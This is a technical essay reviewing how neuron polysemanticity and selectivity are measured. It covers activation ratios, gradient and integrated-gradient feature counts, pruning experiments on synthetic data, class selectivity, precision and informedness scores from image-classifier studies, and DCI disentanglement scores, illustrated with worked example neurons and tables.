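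This is a mathematical construction, and training might not find it. Shi and colleagues point out that the formula for its width contains the eighth power of a logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million features. The example with f1 and f2 shows that a small network can contain a conjunction neuron without being that wide.

Negative biases can also give a mixed neuron a perfect score. For example, the neuron ReLU(f1 + 0.6·f2 + 0.6·f3 − 0.8) has a ratio of 1 because f1, with an activation of 0.2, is the only feature that activates it alone. But f2 and f3 together produce an activation of 0.4, twice as much as f1. The monosemantic neurons of Jermyn and colleagues had negative biases and nonzero weights on hundreds of features, and their ratios alone cannot rule out that some of those features activate them in combination.

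Positive biases cause the opposite error. The neuron ReLU(f1 + 0.1) depends only on f1, but its activation is 0.1 even when no feature is present. With 512 features, its activation is 1.1 for f1 and 0.1 for each of the other 511, so its ratio is about 0.02 and its effective number of features is about 47. Subtracting the activation for an empty input would correct this, but the formula does not do so. This matters because polysemantic neurons in the 2022 networks tended to have positive biases. Those neurons did mix features, but their ratios partly reflect activity that no feature caused.

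### What single-feature inputs require

To present one feature alone, the experimenter must know how features map to inputs. This was easy in the 2022 experiment because the input for feature j was column j of the random matrix. But nobody can make a photograph that contains "red" and no other feature.

The activation ratio also requires that each feature can occur alone, which is impossible if one feature requires another. In the handwritten digits example, setting a circle's coefficient to 1 and its pixels' coefficients to 0 describes an image that cannot exist. Switching on the pixels as well gives a possible image, but then the neuron may be responding to the pixels rather than the circle.

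Even when single-feature inputs are possible, they may be unlike the training data. With 512 independent features, each present with probability 1/64, only about one example in 390 contains exactly one feature. The score also depends on the feature's strength. Features in the main experiment had strengths between 0 and 1, and the test used the maximum, 1. At a strength of 0.5, the neuron responsible for the second bend at 0.8 would not activate and would score 0, even though the network was the same.

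Statisticians call this kind of test one-factor-at-a-time analysis. It measures the effect of changing one input of a model while keeping the others fixed. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* describes it as the most popular approach to sensitivity analysis in the literature, despite its known shortcomings. Conjunction neurons show one of these shortcomings, since changing either input alone has no effect.

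In a synthetic task, one can also switch on features in pairs. With 512 features there are 130,816 pairs, which is manageable for a small network. Testing them all would reveal the conjunction neuron and show that adding f2 to f3 switches off neuron B. A neuron that activates only when three features are on together would still appear unused, and testing every triple would take more than 22 million inputs.

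## The gradient-based feature count

The activation ratio misses f2's effect on neuron B, but a derivative taken while f3 is present can show it. Plettscher uses such derivatives to count the features per neuron. The method comes from a bachelor's thesis with explicit definitions and public code, but it is not an established standard.

Let g_i = ∂n(m(f))/∂f_i be the derivative of the neuron's activation with respect to feature i, taken through the input mapping m. The neuron's degree of polysemanticity is

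P = Σ_i |g_i| / max_j |g_j|

with P = 0 if every derivative is zero. This is the reciprocal of the activation ratio with absolute derivatives in place of activations. A neuron with k equal derivatives and no others scores k. More generally, P − 1 is the combined strength of all the other features relative to the strongest one. A network's score is the average over its neurons.

Plettscher states the formula for linear networks, in which the derivatives are the same for every input. If we ignore the ReLUs in the example network, the derivatives are simply the weights:

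- neuron A: (1, 1, 0), so P = 2/1 = 2
- neuron B: (0, −1, 1), so P = 2/1 = 2

Inhibition counts as much as excitation here, as the influence version of "represents" requires.

### A threshold or an entropy instead

Plettscher considered two other ways of condensing the derivatives. One is to count those whose absolute value exceeds a threshold, which follows directly from the thesis's definition of "represents". But someone has to choose the threshold by hand, and a derivative barely above it counts as much as a much larger one. The count also depends on the neuron's scale. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. It also doubles the neuron's derivatives, which may push more of them over the threshold, whereas P stays the same.

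The other option is to convert the derivatives to shares, p_i = |g_i| / Σ_j |g_j|, and compute their entropy, H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i. The entropy is low if a few features dominate and high if many contribute equally. Plettscher thinks it captures the right property but objects that it is not a count of features, and that it is the same for a neuron representing one feature as for a neuron representing none.

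Neither objection is decisive. The exponential of the entropy, e^H, is a count, since k equal shares give H = ln k and so e^H = k. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) places it in the same family of effective numbers as P, the reciprocal of the activation ratio, where e^H has order 1 and P has order infinity. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses e^H to calculate the number of effective features from the activations of a sparse autoencoder. For the neuron that represents nothing, the shares are 0/0, so the entropy is undefined. The formula for P is also undefined in this case, and Plettscher sets P to 0. One could set e^H to 0 in the same way, and a neuron with one feature would still score 1.

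The choice matters when derivatives differ in size. The table uses the earlier pair of neurons, which both have an effective number of 2. The first neuron now has two derivatives of 1, and the second has one derivative of 1 and a hundred of 0.01.

| Measure | Two equal derivatives | One strong, 100 weak |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 |
| e^H | 2 | 20 |
| Count above 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Count above 0.001 | 2 | 101 |

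P measures the total strength of the weak features but not their number, so anyone who cares about the number should also report e^H.

### Differentiating through the input mapping

Plettscher differentiates with respect to the feature coefficients, not the network's inputs. To see why, suppose the input mapping rotates two features by 45 degrees:

- x1 = (f1 − f2)/√2
- x2 = (f1 + f2)/√2

and two linear neurons undo the rotation:

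- n1 = (x1 + x2)/√2 = f1
- n2 = (x2 − x1)/√2 = f2

Each neuron has two weights of equal size, so applying the formula to the raw weights gives both neurons a count of 2. Calculated through the mapping, their derivatives with respect to the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which give the correct count of 1, since both neurons are pure.

This calculation is older than the literature on polysemanticity. In blind signal separation, the task is to recover independent signals s from recorded mixtures x = As by finding a matrix W such that Wx returns the signals, up to their order and scale. Amari, Cichocki and Yang, in *A New Learning Algorithm for Blind Signal Separation*, scored their method with an index computed from the entries p_ij of the product WA:

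E = Σ_i (Σ_j |p_ij| / max_k |p_ik| − 1) + Σ_j (Σ_i |p_ij| / max_k |p_kj| − 1)

The bracket in the first sum is Plettscher's count for output i, minus 1. The second sum does the same for each signal, so it penalizes signals spread over several outputs. The index is 0 only if each output carries one signal and each signal reaches one output, as in the rotated example. *Linear Independent Component Analysis via Optimal Transport* (2026) still uses the index, divided by twice the number of signals. Plettscher derived the row formula from the activation ratio instead, and has no column term because a feature spread over several pure neurons does not make any of them polysemantic.

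Amari and colleagues assumed as many mixtures as signals and an invertible A, so a perfect W always exists. Compressed inputs offer no such guarantee. Suppose three features reach the network through two inputs, in directions 120 degrees apart:

- f1: (1, 0)
- f2: (−1/2, √3/2)
- f3: (−1/2, −√3/2)

These directions add up to zero. For a linear neuron with weights w, the derivative for each feature is the dot product of w with that feature's direction, so the three derivatives also add up to zero. The derivative with the largest absolute value must cancel the other two, so its absolute value equals the sum of theirs. The three absolute values therefore add up to twice the largest, and P = 2 for any nonzero weights. A trained neuron and a random one get the same score, so the score contains no information about what the network learned.

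Larger input mappings usually leave some room for learning, but they still impose a minimum. Let q features have directions of length 1, evenly spread over d input dimensions in the sense of a tight frame. Then Σ_i g_i² = (q/d)‖w‖², and the largest derivative, G = max_i |g_i|, is at most ‖w‖. Since |g_i| ≥ g_i²/G for every feature,

P = Σ_i |g_i| / G ≥ Σ_i g_i² / G² ≥ q/d

With 32 features and 10 inputs, no linear neuron could score below 3.2 if the encoder spread the feature directions evenly. A trained encoder may not spread them evenly, which changes the minimum. But by the earlier argument about compressed inputs, every neuron must still respond to at least 23 of the 32 features if every set of ten directions is linearly independent. A score of 5 is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the scores of random neurons that receive the same inputs, or with the lowest score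 that any weights could achieve.

### Integrated gradients for nonlinear networks

In a network with ReLUs, the derivative depends on the input. B's derivative with respect to f3 is 1 when f3 is larger than f2, and 0 when it is smaller. To get one number for each neuron and feature, Plettscher uses integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed to divide a network's output among its inputs. The method compares an input x with a baseline x′, usually an input without any signal, and averages the derivative along the straight line between them:

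IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Sundararajan and colleagues motivate this with the function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so using it alone to measure the effect of x would wrongly give no effect. The average derivative along the path from 0 to 2 is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the actual change in the output.

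For each feature, Plettscher uses an all-zero baseline and an input that is 1 for that feature and 0 for the others. The function F is the neuron's activation n(m(f)), and an average over 50 points replaces the integral. The absolute values of the results are then used instead of |g_i| in the formula for P.

For neuron A, the paths along f1 and f2 each give 1 and the path along f3 gives 0, so P = 2. For neuron B, the path along f3 gives 1. Along f2, the input to the ReLU is −α, which is negative everywhere after the start, so the derivative is 0 at all 50 points and the path gives 0. B's count is therefore 1.

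The nonlinear version of the metric therefore drops the inhibition that Plettscher's definition of "represents" was meant to include.

This follows from a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness: the attributions of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). If x differs from the baseline only in feature i, every other feature gets zero and feature i gets the whole difference. In Plettscher's setup, integrated gradients therefore reduce to

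IG_i = n(m(only f_i = 1)) − n(m(0))

The 50 derivatives approximate the difference between two activations, which running the network twice would give exactly. So the nonlinear count is the reciprocal of the activation ratio, except that it subtracts the activation for an empty input and uses absolute values.

Subtracting the baseline activation improves the formula. The neuron ReLU(f1 + 0.1), whose bias gave it an effective number of about 47 features in a set of 512, now scores exactly 1. The formula also detects inhibition if the neuron is active at the baseline. For ReLU(f3 − f2 + 0.5), the activation is 0.5 with no features, 1.5 with f3 and 0 with f2. The changes are 1 and −0.5, so P = 1.5. This still understates the effect of f2, because the activation cannot fall below zero. The conjunction neuron ReLU(f1 + f2 − 1.5) still scores 0, the same as a neuron that never fires.

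Plettscher chose integrated gradients partly for their formal guarantees, but these do not cover B. One guarantee is that a feature gets a nonzero attribution if changing it alone from its baseline value changes the output. Another is that a feature gets zero if the function does not depend on it. B depends on f2, but changing f2 alone from its baseline of zero does not change the output. Neither condition applies, so f2 can get an attribution of zero without violating either guarantee.

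Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal attributions to inputs with identical roles and values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that the method still depends on assumptions despite such uniqueness results, because they fix the class of attributions and the path in advance. The choice of path doesn't affect Plettscher's count, because only one coefficient changes and every path that moves steadily from the baseline to the input therefore covers the same line. The choice of baseline does matter. If f3 were present in both the baseline and the input, f2 would get an attribution of −1 in neuron B.

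#### Sampling the derivatives

Plettscher considered sampling many combinations of coefficients and taking the mean or maximum of the derivatives, but chose integrated gradients because they seemed clearer. For the example network, sampling would have kept the inhibition, because B's derivatives are (0, −1, 1) wherever it is active. The derivatives for f2 and f3 therefore have the same mean and the same maximum in absolute value.

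| Neuron | Derivatives, ReLU ignored | Integrated gradients from zero | Sampled absolute derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The maximum also best fits the thesis's definition, which depends on whether the derivative is large for *some* combination of coefficients. But finding rare combinations requires many samples. If f1 and f2 are each present with probability 1/64, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the conjunction neuron is active in only about one example in 32,768.

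A neuron in a deeper layer can compute |f1 − f2|, whose derivative with respect to f1 is 1 for some inputs and −1 for others. These values can cancel to zero in a plain average, so one must take absolute values before averaging.

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) provides a precedent for sampling by extending the index of Amari and colleagues to nonlinear mixtures. It computes a version of the index with squared entries at each data point, using the derivatives through the true mixing function, and averages the results over the data. For polysemanticity, averaging the counts at each point instead of the derivatives can hide mixing. For example, a deeper neuron can compute max(f1, f2), the larger of two features. Wherever the features differ, only the larger has a nonzero derivative, so the count is 1 at each of these points and on average. But both features affect the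 neuron's output, and averaging their absolute derivatives before counting gives 2 if each is larger equally often.

I think integrated gradients are still a defensible choice, though. With the three directions 120 degrees apart, the neuron ReLU(x1) fires for f1 alone and stays silent for f2 alone and f3 alone. Its count is 2 if the ReLU is ignored and 1 with integrated gradients. With this arrangement, any ReLU neuron without a bias scores 1 with integrated gradients if its weights point within 30 degrees of a feature's direction, which is true of half of all possible directions. Ignoring inhibition here gives the neuron credit for the selectivity it gains by subtracting the other features. But it also makes scores from linear and nonlinear networks measure different things, so they are not comparable.

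### Total feature dimensionality

Two networks can have the same average P even if one represents 3 features and the other 100. To tell them apart, Plettscher adds a measure of coverage. The share of neuron n that belongs to feature i is

D_n(i) = |g_i| / Σ_j |g_j|

and the total feature dimensionality of a network with q features is

D = (1/q) · Σ_i min(1, Σ_n D_n(i))

The cap at 1 stops redundant neurons from compensating for missing features. If three neurons all respond only to f1 and the list contains three features, D is 1/3 with the cap and 1 without it.

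In the example network, with the ReLUs ignored, A splits evenly between f1 and f2, and B splits evenly between f2 and f3. The totals for f1, f2 and f3 are 1/2, 1 and 1/2, so D = 2/3. With integrated gradients, B is assigned entirely to f3, and the totals are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. D is still 2/3, although f2's share has halved.

Unlike capacity, D does not depend on the angles between feature directions. Suppose 32 neurons all compute f1 + f2 + … + f32. Each feature gets a 1/32 share of every neuron, and its shares add up to 1 across the layer, so D reaches its maximum. But the neurons all output the same number, and each feature's capacity is only 1/32. A high D shows that every feature affects the neurons, but not that a later layer could tell the features apart.

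This weakens one of the checks in the thesis, which takes a D close to 1 as a sign that a network represents its features well. The network in the first experiment had 160 hidden neurons and 32 features. If no neuron is silent, the shares add up to 160, an average of five per feature, but a feature needs a total of only 1 to reach the cap.

### The synthetic data and the pruning experiments

Plettscher built these measures to test whether pruning a network (removing some of its parameters) makes the remaining neurons more polysemantic. One might expect this because fewer neurons would have to represent the same features.

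The data come from two auxiliary networks. The *Feature Model* is a network with random weights that supplies the ground truth: its hidden neurons are the features, their activations are the feature coefficients, and its output is the correct answer. The *encoder* is the compressing half of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. It serves as the input mapping. The procedure for each dataset has four steps:

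1. Draw random feature coefficients between 0 and 1, leaving each feature absent with a fixed probability.
2. Search for an input to the Feature Model that produces hidden activations close to these coefficients.
3. Run the Feature Model on that input to get the correct output.
4. Train the autoencoder on the coefficients, and use its encoder to compress them into the inputs for the network under study.

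The design provides everything needed to calculate P, including the input mapping. It can also produce features that depend on each other, since a Feature Model with several hidden layers computes later features from earlier ones. This makes the data more realistic but P harder to interpret. P treats a feature and the features computed from it as separate, and integrated gradients switch on a later feature while leaving the earlier ones at zero, a combination the Feature Model may be unable to produce.

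In the simplest experiment, all networks were linear and the Feature Model had one hidden layer, so no feature depended on another. The encoder compressed 32 features into 10 inputs, and an average of 9.6 features were present in each example. The network under study had hidden layers of 128 and 32 neurons and two outputs. The dataset had 3,200 examples, 30 percent of them held out for testing, and the network trained for 50 epochs. Its total feature dimensionality was about 0.95. Average polysemanticity fell by about 2 percent during training.

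Plettscher then removed the neurons with the smallest average incoming weights and retrained the network for another 50 epochs. With about 70 percent of the parameters removed, polysemanticity was close to its original level. In a version with dropout, which randomly switches off half of the hidden neurons at each training step, polysemanticity fell slightly after pruning.

Five more experiments varied the number of features and the type of network. The table gives the change in average polysemanticity at high pruning ratios.

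| Network | Features → inputs | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 32 → 10 | No clear change | Slight decrease |
| Linear | 64 → 10 | Increase of over 5% | Slight decrease |
| ReLU | 16 → 5 | Little change | Little change |
| ReLU | 32 → 10 | Decrease of about 5% | Decrease of about 11% |
| ReLU | 64 → 10 | Decrease | No clear trend |
| ReLU | 128 → 10 | Decrease | Decrease |

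Plettscher reasonably concludes that the effect of pruning is not definitive, though polysemanticity tends to fall in some cases. The one clear increase comes from an experiment in which polysemanticity also dropped by about 7 percent between pruning ratios of 0.16 and 0.18, so the fluctuations were as large as the overall change. Because each experiment used a different Feature Model, the linear and ReLU versions cannot be compared directly, even where their settings match.

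Training also had mixed effects. Polysemanticity often fell, but it rose in the ReLU network with 32 features. In the ReLU network with 64 features, it rose by about 6 percent without dropout and fell by about 19 percent with dropout.

Plettscher suggests that pruning may lower polysemanticity by removing neurons with less relevant features, so that the remaining neurons need not take on those features. But the average score could also drop because some neurons have gone silent. A silent neuron, which responds to no feature, scores 0, while a perfectly pure neuron scores 1. If ten neurons each score 2 and five of them go silent, the average drops to 1, although none of the active neurons has become purer. Removing high-scoring neurons would also lower the average without changing the rest. Reporting the number of silent neurons and comparing each surviving neuron's score before and after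 retraining would separate these explanations.

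## Selectivity scores from labelled examples

For photographs, researchers have labels, such as "cat" or "school bus", but no single-feature inputs or derivatives with respect to feature coefficients. They therefore record a neuron's activations on many labelled examples and compare them across classes. The best-known scores of this kind come from studies of image classifiers published between 2015 and 2020.

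### Class averages

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, averaged a neuron's activation over the examples of each class and defined a class selectivity index:

s = (m_max − m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest)

Here m_max is the highest class average and m_rest is the average over all other classes. The formula follows indices that neuroscientists use for brain cells. If activations cannot be negative, s ranges from 0, when every class has the same average, to 1, when only one class activates the neuron.

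In the example network, each single-feature input can serve as a class. Neuron A's averages are 1, 1 and 0, so m_max = 1, m_rest = 1/2 and s = 1/3. Neuron B's averages are 0, 0 and 1, so s = 1.

The index is closely related to the activation ratio. Let N be the sum of the class averages divided by the largest one, which is the effective number from earlier with classes in place of features. With C classes of equal size, m_rest = m_max · (N − 1)/(C − 1), and therefore

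s = (C − N) / (C + N − 2)

So the index depends on both the number of classes and the neuron. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a neuron can respond equally to 53 classes and still score above 0.9. Converting s back to N makes scores from different datasets easier to compare.

Other label-based scores depend on the list of classes in different ways. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) measures how surprisingly strong a neuron's link to each concept is, and defines selectivity as one concept's share of the total. This score tends to be higher when the list of concepts is shorter. *Olfactory-Inspired Sparse Combinatorial Coding for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2026) divides the difference between the highest and lowest class averages by the highest. Neuron A would get the maximum score of 1 because it does not respond to f3, even though it responds equally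 to f1 and f2.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index. They therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class. Batch normalization, a method that rescales activations during training, lowered the index but raised the mutual information.

A high index also does not show that a network needs the unit. When Morcos and colleagues silenced single units in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the more selective units tended to matter less (rank correlation −0.43). In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a penalty on the index to the training loss. One network's average index fell by a factor of about 2.5 with no drop in accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop of about 2 percent. The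 penalty could have只moved selectivity from single neurons to other directions in the layer, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation with the highest index. They concluded that the penalty had suppressed selectivity more generally.

### Top activations and detection

Precision is the share of a unit's most strongly activating examples that belong to the most common class among them. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues measured it on each unit's top 60 images by asking people what the images had in common, and they called a unit an object detector if its precision exceeded 0.75. Later studies used class labels instead of human raters.

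Localist selectivity is much stricter. A unit is localist for a class if its activation is higher for every example of that class than for any example of another class. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, also count units whose activation is lower for every example of the class than for any other example. They trained small networks on artificial data in which each of ten classes had its own block of shared bits. Localist units appeared, usually making up 0 to 10 percent of the hidden layer. These units disappeared when the researchers erased about 40 percent of each shared block, and became rare when the network had one output per class.

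Signal-detection measures treat the unit as a detector that reports a class whenever its activation exceeds a threshold. Recall is the share of the class's examples above the threshold, and specificity is the share of all other examples below it. Informedness combines them:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

A unit's maximum informedness is its highest informedness across all classes and activation thresholds. Recall at perfect precision is the share of a class's examples that activate the unit more than any example from another class does. It equals 1 if the unit is localist in the usual sense.

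With equally many examples of each single-feature input, the two example neurons score as follows.

| Measure | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 1/3 | 1 |
| Precision | 1/2 | 1 |
| Maximum informedness | 1/2 | 1 |
| Recall at perfect precision | 0 | 1 |

All four measures rank B above A, and none shows that f2 can switch B off. On real networks, the measures produce different rankings.

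### The same units under different measures

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared the measures on more than 5,000 hidden units of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. No unit was localist. Yet in the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined had a class selectivity index above 0.9, while only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Across all units, the index and precision had a correlation of 0.38, and each had a correlation of about 0.15 with maximum informedness.

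They also tested units that an earlier study had labelled as bus detectors in GoogLeNet and VGG-16, two slightly newer classifiers. The table shows some of the most informative units, with precision computed from the top 100 images.

| Unit | Class selectivity index | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet fc7.255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| AlexNet fc6.1199 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| AlexNet fc7.31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| AlexNet fc6.582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
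| VGG-16, a "bus" unit | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| VGG-16, another "bus" unit | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| GoogLeNet, a "bus" unit | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| GoogLeNet, another "bus" unit | 0.52 | 0.00 |

Unit fc7.31 had the highest index of any hidden unit, but at most 11 of its top 100 images came from one class. By the formula above, an index of 0.94 with 1,000 classes corresponds to an effective number of about 32 classes. Unit fc7.0 had an index of 0.813 for "maypole" and would have had 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among its top images was "orangutan".

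High precision could be misleading too. Unit fc6.1199 looks like a monarch butterfly detector because 59 of its top 60 images show monarchs, but a threshold set at those 60 images misses 95 percent of the 1,241 monarchs in the dataset. 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. The highest recall at perfect precision for any unit in the network was only 0.08, for fc7.255, another monarch unit.

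Gale and colleagues prefer signal-detection measures because these count both missed examples and false alarms. Precision ignores every image outside the top 60 or 100, and many zeros can dominate the averages in the index. Gale and colleagues suggest that a unit might reasonably be called a detector if, at some threshold, it has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. None of the units they examined came close to being a reliable detector.

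One of their figures needs careful reading, however. Unit fc6.1199 had a maximum informedness of 0.82, but they report that over 99 percent of the images above the corresponding threshold were false alarms. This must be a share of the images above the threshold. The paper defines the false-alarm rate as the share of non-monarchs above the threshold, and if that were over 99 percent, informedness would be below 0.01. The figure is so high largely because monarchs make up only 0.17 percent of the images. Even if a unit caught 95 percent of the monarchs and rejected 95 percent of everything else, about 97 percent of the images above its threshold would be false alarms. The low recall at strict thresholds is better evidence against calling these units detectors.

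Averages can also hide how few examples a unit responds to. Leavitt and Morcos describe a unit that fires for only ten cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Its index is 1 because no other class activates it, but its precision is 0.11. They computed precision over the 1,000 images with the highest activations, but 990 of these have zero activation, and about a tenth of those are cats by chance. Precision would be about 0.25 over the top 60 images and 1 over the top ten.

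Gale and colleagues constructed the opposite case, a unit that responds strongly to everything but slightly more to one class. If its activation is 0.9 for that class and 0.8 for all others, its precision is 1 but its index is only 0.06. The unit even counts as localist, although it is active for every image.

The unit with ten cats is a poor cat detector, but it may not be polysemantic, since it may respond to exactly one feature, such as a particular pose. Low recall shows that a unit does not represent the whole class, but a unit can have low recall without mixing unrelated features. The failure to find object detectors in AlexNet therefore leaves open how polysemantic its units are.

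### Later tests of the measures

Newer work has also found problems with informedness. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scores that measure how well a label describes a neuron. The tests started with a correct label and either removed it from a random half of its examples or added it to equally many wrong ones. A good score should fall in both cases. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90 percent of neurons, both in vision and language models and in simulations of ideal neurons.

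Only five scores passed, including correlation and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). Adding wrong labels never lowered precision over top activations, because extra labels can't reduce the share of top images that carry the label. Oikarinen and colleagues call this score "recall", since they treat the neuron's firing as the truth and the label as the prediction. Removing labels often failed to lower the difference between class averages (the numerator of the class selectivity index) or a rescaled version of informedness.

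Removing half the labels has the same effect as scoring a polysemantic neuron against only one of its two features. If a neuron fires equally for every example of two classes and for nothing else, its scores for either class depend on how many classes there are.

| Measure | 3 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.999 |
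| Precision | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 score | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With 1,000 classes, this neuron would score as almost perfectly pure on both the index and informedness. Informedness barely falls because the second class is a tiny share of the other examples, so it has little effect on specificity. The mixing does show up in precision and F1. F1 is the safer of the two because it also penalizes a neuron that responds to only a few examples of its class.

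F1 can also separate neurons that look alike at first. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared two neurons that both respond to JavaScript. For each neuron, they ranked code in several programming languages by activation and selected from the top as much code as there was JavaScript in the collection. One neuron, in the 6.9-billion-parameter language model Pythia, had an F1 score of 0.98. The other scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection, and seemed to respond to web programming more broadly.

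So a hidden neuron can detect a labelled class extremely well, though Gale and colleagues found no such neuron in AlexNet. But this is one selected neuron, and the test contained only code, so it could not show whether the neuron also responds to something unrelated in ordinary text. Dravid and colleagues themselves note that monosemanticity has no agreed operational definition.

F1 still requires a threshold. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) avoids this by ranking sentences by activation and using average precision, which summarizes precision over the whole ranking.

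### What the labels leave out

All these scores treat the labels as the features. Suppose a neuron fires equally for every image that shows fur, and four of the ten classes in a dataset are furry animals. The neuron responds to exactly one feature, but its index is 0.5, its precision is 0.25 and its effective number of classes is 4. If "fur" were a label, the neuron would score as a perfect detector. Oikarinen and colleagues give a similar example with a neuron for pets. Only two thirds of the images that activate it match the label "dog", but all of them match "pet".

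Labels can also hide mixing. A neuron might respond to yellow paint and, separately, to rows of windows. If both occur mainly on school buses in the dataset, the neuron looks like a pure school-bus neuron. In a synthetic task, the experimenter can prevent both errors by using the true features as labels and making them independent.

Most of the scores also assume that each example belongs to only one class. A photograph labelled "street sign" may also contain a bus, and a bus neuron's response to it then counts as an error. With synthetic data, every feature present can be labelled, which can reveal inhibition. Suppose the inputs are f1 alone, f2 alone, f3 alone, and f2 with f3, all equally common. Neuron B then fires for only half of the examples that contain f3, so its recall for f3 is 1/2. Its index is still 1, because it never fires without f3. Comparing the f3 examples with and without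 f2 would show that f2 inhibits the neuron.

The index also assumes that a class average is informative, but a few strong activations and many weak ones can have the same average, as the unit with ten cats illustrates. Leavitt and Morcos had to shift activations that could be negative before computing the index, and shifting activations changes its value. For example, adding 1 to the activations of a neuron with class averages of 1 and 0 lowers its index from 1 to 1/3.

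Neuroscientists have long studied neurons that respond to combinations of variables. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* credits the term "mixed selectivity" to Rigotti and colleagues, who used it for cells in the prefrontal cortex. It distinguishes linear mixing, in which the effects of the variables add up, from nonlinear mixing, in which the effect of one variable depends on another.

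Nonlinear mixing can be useful. With binary features, no linear readout of f1 and f2 can indicate whether exactly one is present. Adding the conjunction neuron from earlier makes this possible, because f1 + f2 − 4·ReLU(f1 + f2 − 1.5) is 1 if exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* describes the same advantage for brain cells, whose mixed responses allow simple linear classifiers to read out complex patterns. Shi and colleagues explain that mixing can also have a drawback, since certain kinds made the individual stimuli harder to recover in a model by Orhan and Ma. They also caution against equating mixed selectivity with superposition.

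## Disentanglement scores

Class labels place each example in a single group, whereas research on disentangled representations uses data in which several known properties vary at once, such as the shape, size and position of an object in a generated image. The field calls these properties "factors of variation", and they are features with known coefficients. Disentanglement scores compare every unit of a representation with every feature and summarize the results in one or two numbers. A unit is usually one coordinate of an autoencoder's narrow layer, but the same calculations work for neurons.

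### One feature per unit, or one unit per feature

"Disentangled" can mean that each unit captures only one feature, which is the opposite of polysemantic, or that each feature sits in only one unit, which may also capture other features. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) illustrates the difference with rectangles of length x and width y. If four units hold x, x², y and y³, each unit captures only one feature, but each feature sits in two units. If a single unit mixes x and y, each feature sits in only one unit, but that unit captures both features.

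The rows of the neuron-by-feature matrix show whether each unit represents only one feature, and the columns show whether only one unit represents each feature. The index of Amari and colleagues added a row term to a column term. Later scores mostly separate the two properties, but it is often unclear from a score's name which one it measures.

### DCI: scoring rows and columns by entropy

Eastwood and Williams proposed DCI in 2018. The letters stand for disentanglement (one feature per unit), completeness (one unit per feature) and informativeness (how accurately the units predict the features). Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, describe the calculation for m units and n features:

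1. For each feature, train a predictor that estimates its coefficient from the activations of all the units.
2. Measure how much the predictor for feature j relies on unit i, and call this importance R_ij. For lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero, the importance is the absolute weight. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it reflects how much the splits on that unit improve the prediction.
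3. Convert each unit's row to shares p_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_ik, and compute the unit's disentanglement D_i = 1 + Σ_j p_ij log_n p_ij.
4. Convert each feature's column to shares q_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_kj, and compute the feature's completeness C_j = 1 + Σ_i q_ij log_m q_ij.

Both scores are 1 minus an entropy, with the logarithm's base chosen so that the result lies between 0 and 1. Overall completeness is the plain average over features. Overall disentanglement is an average over units, weighted by each unit's share of the total importance, so units that predict nothing do not count.

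For the example network, the absolute weights can serve as the importance matrix, purely for illustration.

| | f1 | f2 | f3 | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Completeness | 1 | 0 | 1 | |

Each neuron represents two of the three features equally, so its disentanglement is 1 − log₃ 2 ≈ 0.37. Features f1 and f3 are each represented by one neuron, so their completeness is 1. Feature f2 is spread evenly over both neurons, so its completeness is 0.

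Disentanglement rescales the effective number of features from earlier. If N = e^H is that number for a unit and n is the number of features in the list, then D = 1 − ln N / ln n. A unit that splits evenly between two features scores 0 when n = 2, 0.37 when n = 3, 0.70 when n = 10 and 0.89 when n = 512. Converting D back to N makes scores from different tasks comparable.

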